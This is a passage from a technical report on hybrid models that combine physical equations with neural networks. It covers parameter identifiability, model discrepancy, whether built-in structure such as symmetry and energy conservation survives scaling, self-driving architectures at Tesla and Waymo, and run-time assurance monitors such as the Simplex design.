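No range gives the true value of 0.65, and more data only makes the engineer more confident in a wrong one. With 91 observations from the highest range, the estimate is 17 standard deviations from the true value. The three estimates differ because $\beta$ reflects friction as well as efficiency, and friction is greater at high effort.

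Whether this matters depends on what the parameter is for. O'Hagan distinguishes tuning parameters, which exist only to make a model fit, from physical parameters, whose true values people want to know. The fitted value of 0.605 works well as a tuning parameter for efforts up to 2, but it is wrong as an estimate of the machine's efficiency. Using the true value can also make predictions worse. At an effort of 6, the machine does 3.0 units of work, while the model predicts 3.6 with the fitted efficiency and 3.9 with the true one, because the model leaves out friction.

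O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. A two-parameter model fitted to the first part of the run predicted a peak temperature of 19.4, but the real peak was 12.2. The same model fitted to a longer stretch of data gave a peak of 11.9, but an initial heating rate of 12.8 instead of 10. Of the three data ranges O'Hagan tried, the one that gave the most accurate peak temperature also gave the least accurate heating rate.

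### Adding a discrepancy term

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed the standard repair in 2001. They add an unknown function $\delta(x)$ to the model:

$$y=\beta x+\delta(x)+\text{noise}.$$

This function is the model discrepancy, the difference between the model and reality. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as a Gaussian process, a random function that takes similar values at nearby inputs, and estimate it together with $\beta$. The result is a parallel hybrid with a Gaussian process in place of the network. According to *Efficient Calibration for Imperfect Computer Models* (2015), people have used the method in radiological protection, spot welding, climate prediction, cosmology and other fields.

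Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan tried a discrepancy term on the simple machine in 2014. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were good and improved as data accumulated. The efficiency estimate became much less certain, which reflected the real uncertainty better, but it still missed the true value of 0.65, and extra data didn't make it more precise. Extrapolation didn't improve with extra data either, because the data stopped at an effort of 4 and so contained no information about the discrepancy at 6 or beyond.

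For any efficiency $\beta$, setting $\delta(x)=\zeta(x)-\beta x$ makes the model reproduce the machine perfectly, so a value of 0.3 fits as well as 0.65. Unlimited data would determine the sum of $\beta x$ and $\delta(x)$ but not how much each contributes, which makes $\beta$ unidentifiable.

Sung and Tuo, in *A review on computer model calibration*, quote Kennedy and O'Hagan's warning that it is "dangerous to interpret" the fitted values as true physical ones. They also write that, as data accumulate, the fitted value converges to a number that depends on the modeller's prior assumptions about the discrepancy, usually in a way that is hard to interpret. The predictions are more robust, and *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) gives conditions under which they converge to the real process.

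Statisticians can instead define the "true" parameter as the value that brings the model closest to reality in squared error, which data can identify. But Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, point out that this value need not be the physical one when the model is imperfect. The simple machine illustrates the difference, since 0.605, 0.565 and 0.529 are the values this definition gives for the three ranges.

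Knowledge about friction can help determine the machine's efficiency, $\beta$, when more data can't. O'Hagan required the discrepancy, $\delta$, to be zero, with zero slope, at zero effort, and to fall after that. The real machine's slope at zero effort is $\beta+\delta'(0)$, so once $\delta'(0)=0$ the efficiency equals that slope, and measurements at low effort can determine it. Reliable extrapolation also requires knowing how the discrepancy behaves where nobody has measured, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

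### Why prediction error cannot choose the theory's parameters

A neural network is more flexible than most discrepancy terms, and engineers usually train it together with the theory's parameters by minimising prediction error. *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models* (Takeishi and Kalousis, 2022) proves that prediction error alone cannot select those parameters.

Suppose an engineer has trained a model $T(x;a)+N(x;w)$, where $T$ is the theory with parameters $a$ and $N$ is a network with weights $w$. The claim is that for any other parameter value $a'$, some weights $w'$ give a training error within $\varepsilon$ of the original, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

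To prove it, write down what the new network would have to compute:

$$g(x)=T(x;a)+N(x;w)-T(x;a').$$

This is a continuous function, so by universal approximation there are weights $w'$ with $|N(x;w')-g(x)|<\eta$ at every training input. The new model's predictions then differ from the old ones by less than $\eta$. If the loss on one example changes by at most $K$ times the change in the prediction, the total loss over $n$ examples changes by less than $nK\eta$. Choosing $\eta=\varepsilon/(nK)$ completes the proof.

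A real network has a fixed size and can't approximate everything, but Takeishi and Kalousis note that the argument holds approximately whenever the network is much more expressive than the theory. They also prove it for other ways of combining the network and the theory, provided the combined model can still approximate any continuous function whatever the theory's parameters are.

That condition fails when the theory is the outermost layer, as in $T(N(x),x)$. The network's output must then pass through the theory, so the model can make only predictions that the theory allows. The theory may rule out the function that the second model must imitate in the proof.

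The serial bioreactor model is a case of this. Its sugar account holds for any growth rate, and adding it up over a run gives

$$k_1=\frac{S_{in}\int F\,dt-\Delta(VS)}{\Delta(VX)},$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from start to finish. The unknown growth rate $\mu$ has dropped out. Suppose the operator feeds in 100 grams of sugar, the sugar in the tank rises by 20 grams and the biomass by 40. The microbes used 80 grams, so $k_1=2$. If the engineer had set $k_1=3$, the model would need 120 grams to grow the same biomass, and no growth-rate network could supply the missing 40.

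The theory can still be wrong here, even though the network can't override it. If the microbes used 8 of those 80 grams just to stay alive, the true $k_1$ is 1.8, but the engineer will still get 2.

### When a hybrid is equivalent to a fully learned model

A network that supplies a rate inside a known differential equation might seem to enjoy the same protection. It doesn't if a known term in the equation does the same kind of job. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, start with a protein that stimulates its own production:

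$$\frac{dX}{dt}=f(X)-dX.$$

Here $X$ is its concentration, $f$ an unknown production law for a network to learn, and $d$ an unknown decay rate. Change the decay rate from $d_1$ to any $d_2$, and change the production law to

$$f_2(X)=f_1(X)+(d_2-d_1)X.$$

Then $f_2(X)-d_2X=f_1(X)-d_1X$, and the concentration follows the same path from every starting point. For example, let $f_1(X)=2X^2/(1+X^2)$ and $d_1=1$. At $X=2$, production is 1.6 and decay is 2, so the concentration falls at a rate of 0.4. With $d_2=1.5$, production is 2.6 and decay is 3, so the concentration again falls at a rate of 0.4. The two models describe quite different biology, because as $X$ increases, production levels off at 2 in the first but rises without limit in the second. Even unlimited data without noise would not be enough to distinguish them, so this is a structural failure of identifiability.

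Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, simulated this system with an S-shaped production law and fitted three models to the same data. All three fitted equally well. The two that contained the S-shaped formula recovered the decay rate. The third had a small network in place of the formula, and a wide range of decay rates fitted about equally well. Repeated training runs produced many different production curves.

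The split matters even when the predictions are identical, because people use models to plan changes. Suppose a drug doubles the decay rate. In the example above, at $X=2$, the first model now predicts a fall of $4-1.6=2.4$ and the second a fall of $6-2.6=3.4$. Although the models agreed on everything in the data, they disagree about the effect of the intervention, which is the prediction that matters most to someone who wants to control the system.

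Loman and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about hybrid models where every variable is measured and every equation contains both an unknown parameter and an unrestricted learned function $f$ of all the variables. Data can determine only the complete right-hand side of each equation, just as in a fully learned model. The hybrid's known terms rule nothing out, because $f$ can be chosen to produce any right-hand side. The hybrid therefore contains no more mechanistic knowledge than the fully learned model.

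The equivalence depends on the learned function's inputs. In an oscillator with position $X$ and velocity $V$, where $dV/dt=f(X)-kX-cV$ and $f$ is learned, $f$ can absorb any change in the stiffness $k$ but not in the damping $c$, because it doesn't take velocity as an input. A designer can prevent the network from absorbing changes in a parameter by leaving out the input that the parameter multiplies, provided the real unknown effect doesn't depend on that variable either.

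Hybrid generative models combine a physical part with a neural part and learn to produce data such as recordings of a swinging pendulum. In *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2024) explain that the data cannot uniquely determine the abstract variables in the neural part, because a network can undo any reshuffling of their values. The neural part can then overpower the physical part, so that physical parameters that would otherwise be identifiable no longer are.

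### Penalties and orthogonal decomposition

The most common reply is to penalise the learned part by adding $\lambda\sum_x N(x)^2$ to the loss. If many splits between theory and network fit equally well, the penalty favours the one that leaves as little as possible for the network to explain.

Takeishi and Kalousis tested this and other penalties. They train a single network to work with any value of the theory's parameters, so they can map how a penalty varies across those values without retraining. On simulated chemicals that react and diffuse, the usual penalty was not lowest at the true diffusion rates, 0.0015 and 0.005. The product of this penalty and another, which discourages correlation between the theory's output and the network's, did have a local minimum at the true rates. They decline to recommend that product because, with real data, nobody would know that it had found the right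 answer.

They also mapped the penalty for real measurements of algae and the tiny animals that eat them. The penalty barely changed with the algae's growth rate, and they advise against interpreting that parameter. Used this way, the method is a good diagnostic because it can show an engineer that a penalty doesn't determine a parameter, though it can't show that the value with the lowest penalty is the true one.

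A more selective approach penalises only the part of the network's output that the physical model could have produced. *Learning for Precision Motion of an Interventional X-ray System* (Kon, de Vos and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a machine that rotates an X-ray source around a patient during surgery. The controller calculates in advance how hard to drive the motor. Its physical model covers inertia, gravity and damping, and a parallel network covers friction and the pull of a cable, which are hard to derive.

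Write the physical model's output over a whole run as $Z\theta$, where $\theta$ holds the masses and damping coefficients and each column of $Z$ is the effect of one of them. Let $P$ be the projection onto everything those columns can produce, let $u$ be the required motor input and $g$ the network's output. The squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\lVert u-Z\theta-g\rVert^2=\lVert P(u-g)-Z\theta\rVert^2+\lVert (I-P)(u-g)\rVert^2 .$$

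The ambiguity arises because a change in $\theta$ can offset any change in $Pg$. Kon and colleagues therefore add the penalty $\lambda\lVert Pg\rVert^2$ and leave the rest of the network's output unpenalized. On the real machine, the controller's tracking error was a fifth of the error with the best physical model alone.

That is a large practical gain, and it singles out one set of physical parameters. But as $\lambda$ grows, those parameters approach the ones obtained by fitting the physical model alone by least squares. If the cable acts partly like extra mass, as Kon and colleagues say, the rotating body's fitted parameters will include some of the cable's effect.

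A third condition is that the engineer fixes the average discrepancy over a chosen region, at zero if there is no better information. This comes from the discrepancy decomposition model, which *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) introduced and Li and Xiong extend. Their version was much more accurate than existing calibration methods at predicting how mirrors for chip-making equipment behave at temperatures far above those in the data.

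O'Hagan's machine makes it possible to compare these conditions, because its true efficiency is known. With unlimited data on efforts up to 2, each condition picks out one value of $\beta$:

| Condition on the discrepancy | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| As small as possible in squared size | 0.605 |
| Orthogonal to the theory's output | 0.605 |
| Averages zero over the whole range | 0.610 |
| Averages zero between efforts of 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.645 |
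| Has zero slope at zero effort | 0.650 |

Each of the five conditions gives a unique answer, and all five answers fit the data equally well. The first three conditions are generic and would apply to any model. The last two use the fact that friction hardly matters in this machine at low effort, and only they give answers close to the truth. So a penalty makes a parameter identifiable, but how well the parameter reflects the physical quantity depends on the assumption behind the penalty.

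### Models that data can pin down

Some hybrids don't need a penalty. Loman and colleagues give the example of two substances that activate each other and decay at the same rate:

$$\frac{dX_1}{dt}=f(X_2)-dX_1,\qquad \frac{dX_2}{dt}=X_1-dX_2 .$$

Suppose an instrument measures only $X_2$. The second equation gives $X_1=\dot X_2+dX_2$, where a dot means a rate of change. Differentiating this and substituting it into the first equation eliminates $X_1$:

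$$\ddot X_2=-2d\,\dot X_2-d^2X_2+f(X_2).$$

The learned function $f$ depends on the level of $X_2$ but not on its speed. If two runs pass through the same level at different speeds, their accelerations differ by $-2d$ times the difference in speed, which gives the decay rate $d$. Subtraction then gives $f$. No change in $f$ can have the same effect as a change in $d$, so here the known structure lets the data determine both.

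This is fragile. Give the two substances separate decay rates $c$ and $d$, and the same calculation yields

$$\ddot X_2=-(c+d)\,\dot X_2+f(X_2)-cd\,X_2 .$$

Now only $c+d$ and $f(X_2)-cdX_2$ are identifiable. Measuring $X_1$ instead of $X_2$ resolves the ambiguity, as long as $d$ isn't zero and $f$ is locally invertible and not a straight line. Loman and colleagues checked this on simulated data by comparing the 25 best fits in each case. The learned curves all agreed with the true one when $X_1$ was measured. With $X_2$ measured, a wide range of curves fitted the data well, but the model's predictions of $X_1$ were wrong.

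Adding sensors is therefore often better than adding penalties, and algebra done before the experiment can show which sensor to add. For predators and prey with unknown interaction laws, Loman and colleagues prove that measuring one species leaves the laws ambiguous, while measuring both determines everything. Even with both measured, the result requires knowing that the interaction vanishes when either species is absent. Without that knowledge, the hybrid model would be equivalent to a fully learned one.

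An unknown that appears in two equations is also easier to estimate. If cells in the bioreactor die at a rate $m$, biomass grows at $\mu-m$ while sugar disappears at a rate of $k_1\mu$ per unit of biomass. From biomass measurements alone, an engineer can determine only the difference $\mu-m$. With sugar measurements as well, the engineer can plot sugar use per unit of biomass against net growth. The points lie on the line $k_1(\mu-m)+k_1m$, whose slope is $k_1$ and whose intercept, divided by $k_1$, gives $m$. This works only if the growth rate varies during the run and both balances are correct.

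For the protein that stimulates its own production, $X$ is the whole state, so there are no further variables to measure, but restricting the learned function $f$ can help. Loman and Baker show that if production must level off at high concentrations, only the true decay rate is possible, because any other rate would make $f$ keep sloping. If production must merely never decrease, the decay rate can't be lower than the true one but may be higher. However, the levelling-off condition applies only at very high concentrations, so a network can satisfy it beyond the range of the data while sloping upwards within that range. Switching production off and measuring how the protein decays would determine the decay rate more directly.

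Identifiability is still a question when the network models the sensor instead of the dynamics. In *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps*, Loman, Browning and Baker (2026) prove that some models with equations of known form and instruments of unknown response are identifiable, and others are not. For example, a substance that decays at an unknown rate $d_1$, measured by an instrument that reads $h(X)$, gives exactly the same readings as one that decays at rate $d_2$, measured by an instrument that reads $h(X^{d_1/d_2})$. Without a calibrated instrument, the readings are consistent with any decay rate.

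For generative models, Ye and colleagues propose giving the network several other recordings from the same system as context before it processes a new one. They prove that this makes the model identifiable under certain assumptions about the distribution of the abstract variables. The method worked much better than existing ones on synthetic and real data, but it requires someone to know which recordings came from the same system.

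### Finite data and identifiability-aware design

This algebra assumes unlimited, noise-free data. To find out what real data can determine, Loman and Baker train the same hybrid 100 to 200 times from different random starting weights, keep the runs that fit well, and plot the learned functions on top of each other. A wide spread proves that the data don't determine the function, but a narrow spread is weaker evidence that they do, because that network or training method might be unable to reach other functions that fit equally well.

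Replacing a formula with a network added very different amounts of uncertainty across Loman and Baker's examples. In the model with two mutually activating substances, the increase was small in most of the conditions they tried. In a model of insects that pass through egg, larval and adult stages, they replaced the formula for larval deaths with a network and used the model to predict the number of eggs, which was not in the data used to fit it. The model's predictions, its one unknown parameter and its learned function all became drastically less certain, even though they had given it the correct values of four other rates.

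*Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* introduces iNODE, a procedure that builds such checks into the choice of network. It treats every weight as a parameter of the differential equation, calculates a confidence interval for it, and selects for networks that are small and accurate and whose weights are well determined. For a simulated oscillator, with no physics built into the network, it chose a design with 32 parameters, whereas an earlier design had 1,362. From a new starting point, the small network's errors were about 4 per cent, compared with 12 and 14 per cent for the large one. The large network's weights were too redundant for confidence intervals to be calculated.

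In a hybrid version, where one of the two equations was known, the widest confidence interval was 881 per cent of the parameter's value. Splitting the same amount of data between two experiments with different starting points cut this to 278 per cent. Removing weights that were both small and poorly determined cut it to 84 per cent. Part of that last improvement is automatic, because the procedure deletes some of the widest intervals. The improvement from varying the experiments is more convincing, and it requires no extra measurements.

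Two things limit what iNODE can establish. Different weights can produce the same function, so the precision of the weights is an imperfect guide to whether the function is right. The known equation in the hybrid test was also exactly true, so the test doesn't show what happens when the equation is wrong. A narrow confidence interval is reassuring only if the equations around the learned part are correct. O'Hagan's regression on the simple machine has a single parameter, and its confidence interval shrinks steadily around the wrong value.

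### One unknown curve

The best reply to the whole argument is that some opacity remains, but not much. A fully learned model of two mutually activating substances has two unknown functions, each with two inputs. The hybrid has one unknown function with one input, which an engineer can plot. Even in the ambiguous case, with separate decay rates and only $X_2$ measured, all the curves that fit differ from each other by a straight line, so they bend in the same places by the same amount. The engineer therefore knows exactly which single number the data leave undetermined and which measurement would determine it. Nobody can describe the uncertainty in a network with 1,362 redundant weights as briefly.

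Being able to plot the learned function is a real gain, but it depends on the function having few inputs. Structure adds no such gain in the simplest case, the single self-activating protein, because a fully learned model of it is also one curve that can be plotted. The plot can also mislead, since a growth curve that compensates for an error in the bioreactor's balances may still look smooth and plausible. Similarly, a network built around named concepts can pass unrelated information through them.

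Comparing fits from different conditions can help detect a model that leaves something out. An engineer who fits the simple machine separately at low and high effort, with 91 observations each, gets efficiencies of 0.611 and 0.528. The difference is nearly four standard deviations, which is good evidence of an omission. With 11 observations each, the estimates are 0.549 and 0.533, so the comparison doesn't reveal the problem.

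## The case that scale makes built-in structure unnecessary

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on reinforcement learning, gave a reason in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) to doubt that engineers will keep writing equations into their models, as this report has assumed so far. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that exploit human knowledge, "and by a large margin". Computation keeps getting cheaper, so a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes one that depends on what its designers know.

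Sutton describes the same sequence in several fields. Researchers build in what they know, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a rival approach based on search and learning overtakes theirs. In chess, deep search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. People now often add learned weather forecasting to the list.

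Sutton's argument covers physical structure too, even though a conservation law isn't a theory about how people think. He lists space, objects and symmetries among the things that designers should leave for the machine to discover. He allows one exception, acknowledging that modern vision networks still use convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is itself a built-in symmetry, because it makes the network respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears in the image.

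Sutton writes about performance and doesn't discuss oversight, but his argument has a serious consequence for it. If structured systems perform worse, companies will deploy the unstructured ones, and theorems about the structured ones will apply to systems that nobody uses. So it matters whether structured systems do fall behind as data and computation grow.

### Rotation and protein structure

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is the case people cite most. A protein has no preferred orientation, so turning the input coordinates should simply turn the prediction. A model $f$ is equivariant to rotation if

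$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

for every rotation $g$ and every input $x$. Suppose a model predicts a force of (2, 0) on an atom whose only neighbour is at (1, 0). After a quarter turn the neighbour is at (0, 1), and an equivariant model must predict (0, 2). If the output is a single number, such as an energy, it should stay the same, which is called invariance.

AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built in. The part that produced the final shape gave each amino acid its own coordinate frame and worked with positions relative to those frames. AlphaFold 3 dropped this. Its final stage works on raw atomic coordinates and learns about rotation by training on randomly rotated copies of the examples, a form of data augmentation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many groups have since done the same. The change doesn't show that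 equivariance was a handicap, because AlphaFold 3 differed from AlphaFold 2 in many other ways.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a standard transformer and an equivariant one to predict how simulated rigid objects fall and collide. When data were scarce the equivariant model did much better, but the standard one caught up when it trained on rotated copies for thousands of passes. More computation did not close the gap in the same way. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant model's error was about half that of the standard one at every budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. The fitted curves, with $C$ for the number of operations, are

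$$L_{\text{standard}}=\frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}},\qquad L_{\text{equivariant}}=\frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}} .$$

The two exponents agree within their margins of error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap ever closes. Taken literally, the curves cross near $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred million times the largest number tested. Counting operations favors the equivariant model, which used the hardware less efficiently. The standard model also had built-in structure. Both networks ignored the order in which the pieces of an object were listed, and both moved each object as a rigid body. Brehmer and colleagues found that the rigid-body constraint improved accuracy substantially.

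*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports a result more damaging to Sutton's position. It studied interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Ten times the computation cut the error of a network without built-in rotational symmetry by about 28 per cent, and that of the most elaborate equivariant network by about 60 per cent, so the advantage of structure grew with scale. A training penalty for breaking the symmetry didn't make error fall faster with computation. The networks differed in more than their symmetry, and each had to fit in the memory of a single processor, so the trend may not continue in much larger models.

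At a larger scale, a model without the symmetry has performed about as well as models with it. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained a network called PET with 730 million parameters and no built-in rotational symmetry. On Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for finding stable materials, PET scored 0.924 on the main measure of detection, and the best equivariant model they compared it with scored 0.925. PET needed more passes through the data because it had to learn the symmetry as well as the chemistry, but each pass took little compute. They also averaged its predictions over a grid of rotations before scoring them, although this made a significant difference to only one of the measures.

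A network can learn rotation well enough to compete with networks that have it built in, but it is unsettled whether learning it is more efficient. *Zatom-1* (2026), which presents a model for molecules and materials, notes that opinion in the field turned against equivariance after AlphaFold 3. Yet an equivariant version of the Zatom-1 network, built for molecules, learned faster and scored higher than the original.

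Rotation is also an unusually easy symmetry to learn. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of a structure a network would need to see if the copies must be about 0.1 ångström apart, the scale on which the energy changes noticeably. For rotation, they divide the surface area of a sphere of radius 4 ångströms around an atom by $0.1^2$.

| Property | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 2 |
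| Rotation | About 20,000 |
| Shifting a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | About 1,000,000 |
| Relabelling 30 neighbouring atoms | $30!$, or about $3\times10^{32}$ |
| Conservation of energy | No simple way to teach it with copies |

This explains why PET drops the built-in rotation symmetry but, like nearly all its rivals, keeps those for shifting and relabelling. The estimates are rough. Santos-Escriche and colleagues studied a simpler task, classifying shapes, and found that a small transformer learned to ignore shifts from few examples and partly extended this to larger shifts than it had trained on. They also found that in a network trained on rotated shapes, the attention scores, which determine how much each point influences the others, barely changed when the shape turned. An inspector could therefore look for a learned symmetry and measure how well it holds, but the symmetry would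 be approximate and the result would apply only to that trained network.

### Forces between atoms

Conservation of energy, the last row of the table, is where dropping the structure has done measurable harm. Most interatomic potentials compute an energy $E(x)$ from the positions $x$ of the atoms and obtain the forces by differentiating it, $F=-\nabla E$. The total energy is $H=\tfrac12 m\lVert v\rVert^2+E(x)$, where $v$ is velocity and $m$ mass. By Newton's law, it changes at the rate

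$$\frac{dH}{dt}=v\cdot F+\nabla E\cdot v=v\cdot(F+\nabla E)=0 .$$

This holds for any smooth network, trained or not. A direct-force model outputs the forces without differentiating an energy, which makes it two to three times faster. Its forces can be written as $-\nabla E+g$, where $g$ is an error that need not be the gradient of any function. Energy then changes at the rate $v\cdot g$.

Even a small error of this kind can build up. Suppose the true force on a ball on a spring is $(-x,-y)$, and a network learns $(-x-0.01y,\;-y+0.01x)$. The learned force is wrong by only 1 per cent everywhere, so it would score very well in a test of accuracy. But if the ball circles anticlockwise, the error always pushes it forwards. Each lap adds about $2\pi\times1$ per cent, or 6.3 per cent, to the ball's energy, which doubles after about 11 laps.

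A force that comes from an energy must satisfy $\partial F_x/\partial y=\partial F_y/\partial x$. In the spring example, these derivatives are −0.01 and 0.01. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) turn this mismatch into a score that runs from 0 for forces that conserve energy to 1 for forces with no conserving part. The spring scores 0.01. On liquid water, their own direct-force model scored 0.004 and ORB, a general-purpose model, scored 0.015.

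They then simulated water with no heat flowing in or out. With gradient forces, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. With their own direct-force model, it rose by 7 degrees per picosecond, and a run in this field may last a thousand picoseconds. With ORB, it rose ten times faster, though ORB was at a disadvantage because it had not been trained on their water data.

Simulators often control temperature with a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities. A gentle thermostat left the water 13 degrees too hot with their model and 51 degrees too hot with ORB. A strong one fixed the temperature but slowed the molecules' movement about fivefold, so the simulation had to run longer and lost the speed that direct forces were supposed to provide. A third kind adjusts all the atoms together. With ORB, it left the hydrogen atoms 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms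 70 degrees too cold, but monitoring only the average temperature would not have revealed this, because the average stayed within about a degree of the 300 kelvin target.

More data and larger models have reduced these failures without removing them. *MatCalc* (2026) compares two versions of a later ORB model that differ only in whether they predict forces directly or compute them from the gradient of the energy. The two were equally accurate on crystal shapes and formation energies. On thermal conductivity, which depends on how the forces change as atoms move, the direct version's error (on a logarithmic scale) was six times as large. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) describes tests that need no correct answers, so anyone who can run a model can apply them. One ORB model scored 0.21 on energy conservation with direct forces and 0.82 with gradient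 forces.

The gradient version's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic. In single precision, which keeps about seven digits, *MatCalc* reports a small energy drift in silicon even with gradient forces.

Leading developers now mostly use both direct forces and forces derived from an energy, at different stages. Bigi and colleagues recommended training a model on direct forces first, because that takes less compute, and then fine-tuning it so that its forces are gradients of an energy. In simulation, they used direct forces for most steps and gradient forces for every eighth. This eliminated the temperature errors and took only about 20 per cent longer than using direct forces alone. Meta's *UMA* (2025) used this training order for its small and medium models, but the schedule for its largest model lists no energy-conserving stage. PET was also trained in this order, and comes from the same laboratory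 as PET-OAM-XL, which reached the top of Matbench Discovery in February 2026 according to EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (2026). The top four models in the July 2026 ranking on Matbench Discovery's *MLFF Phonon Modeling Metrics*, which covers vibrations and heat flow, all derived their forces from an energy.

This field has followed Sutton in dropping built-in rotational structure, but it has mostly kept the energy constraint. Models can train without that constraint at first, but the ones people rely on for simulation usually have it by the end of training.

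### Driving

No equation describes good driving, so structure here means something looser, the division of the task into components. An older, modular self-driving system had separate components that detected objects, predicted their movements and planned a route, and engineers chose what each passed to the next. In an end-to-end system, one network takes in sensor data and outputs a path or steering commands. Tesla switched from a modular system to an end-to-end one. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said at a conference that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports the remark and says that Tesla and Wayve, a British start-up, both expect the Bitter Lesson to favour their designs.

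Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved partway toward a system without built-in structure. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that the company trains end to end, with error signals passing through every component. The components exchange learned vectors whose meaning nobody specified. But the system also produces a list of objects, their attributes and road elements, and Waymo uses this list to check the car's decisions, run simulations and grade the driving.

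Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) favours a few large models that learn from data over "brittle human priors", a view close to Sutton's. But it rejects a single black box, and describes a separate layer in the car that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer also uses AI, so its checks aren't proofs. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo hasn't published the tests behind this statement, and Axios points out that a higher bar would favour the company with the longest record.

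An outsider with access to Waymo's structured outputs could compare the list of objects with a recording of the street. After a crash, an investigator could then tell whether the car had missed a pedestrian or had detected the pedestrian and planned badly. This would be an advantage, but so far the company does the checking itself. The list also doesn't fully explain the car's decisions, because the planner receives the learned vectors too, and something in those vectors could lead to a bad decision even when the list is correct.

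Tesla describes its learned driving as "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" in its *Article 39* filing, which seeks exemptions from European rules on driver assistance. The company asks regulators to judge the results instead. It reports that in North America, cars using the system had 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Engineers also drove 793,000 miles in Europe with no collisions that Tesla attributes to the system.

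Unlike a correct list of objects, these figures describe outcomes on the road. But Tesla acknowledges that the fleet comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic or time of day, and drivers may switch the system on when the driving is easy. A human supervises throughout, so the figures measure the car and the driver together. The European mileage is also small, since no collisions in 793,000 miles is statistically compatible with a true rate of one every 265,000 miles. A regulator can't use fleet statistics to predict what the car will do at a particular junction, or whether the next version of the network will behave the same way.

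### Average accuracy and properties that always hold

In Sutton's examples, the system with the better average performance wins. A speech recogniser that gets one word in a hundred wrong beats one that gets three wrong, and nobody needs a guarantee about any particular word. But a low average error can't substitute for a property that holds for every input when a single violation is unacceptable or when small violations accumulate.

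The best counterargument is that a sufficiently accurate model has the property anyway, or nearly. Real forces conserve energy, so a network that predicts them well must nearly conserve it too. This can be made precise. If the error in the force is never larger than $\delta$, then

$$\left|\frac{dH}{dt}\right|=|v\cdot g|\le\lVert v\rVert\,\delta .$$

Halving the error halves the worst possible drift, so scale helps, but doubling the length of the simulation cancels the gain. $\delta$ also has to be the largest error anywhere the simulation goes, and benchmarks report average errors on test data, which don't limit the largest error. Gradient forces remove the drift without anyone having to know $\delta$, although the energy they conserve may be wrong.

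Scale and guarantees don't always compete. A large learned model can search for a mathematical proof while a small fixed program checks it, so adding computation to the search doesn't weaken the guarantee. Models that compute forces as the gradient of a learned energy are a less complete example, since nearly all of the model is learned and the only fixed part is a single differentiation.

That fixed part stayed in competitive models for a reason that may not apply to other kinds of structure. Without it, simulations overheated and predictions of thermal conductivity were wrong, so users had a practical reason to want it back, and models that had it scored better on a benchmark that covered heat flow. A readable object list in a self-driving car may not make the ride smoother or even lower the average crash rate. It mainly benefits investigators and regulators, so a company under pressure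 to cut cost and delay has little reason to keep it unless regulators require it.

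## The case for putting the structure around the learned part

The argument for outside structure is that a learned controller can be as large and opaque as its makers like if a small component that people understand checks each action before the machine carries it out. Waymo's checking layer does this job in a car, though that layer is partly learned. A constraint layer inside a network usually has to be there during training, whereas an outside component also works with a controller that someone else trained, or with a human operator.

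Hobbs, Mote and colleagues call such a component run-time assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). They point out that the proof of safety doesn't get harder as the controller grows, and that engineers needn't repeat it when they change the controller. This answers much of the argument from scale. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends run-time assurance as a practical complement to testing and proof while complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach.

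### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list only through a verified routine that cannot add, drop or alter an item. They then check the order of the output in a single pass. If the output is late or out of order, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is correct whatever the fast program does, and the proof would still hold if a person did the fast sorting.

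Controlling a machine is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a command is the right one. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after the command, and rejects the command if it might not be.

```
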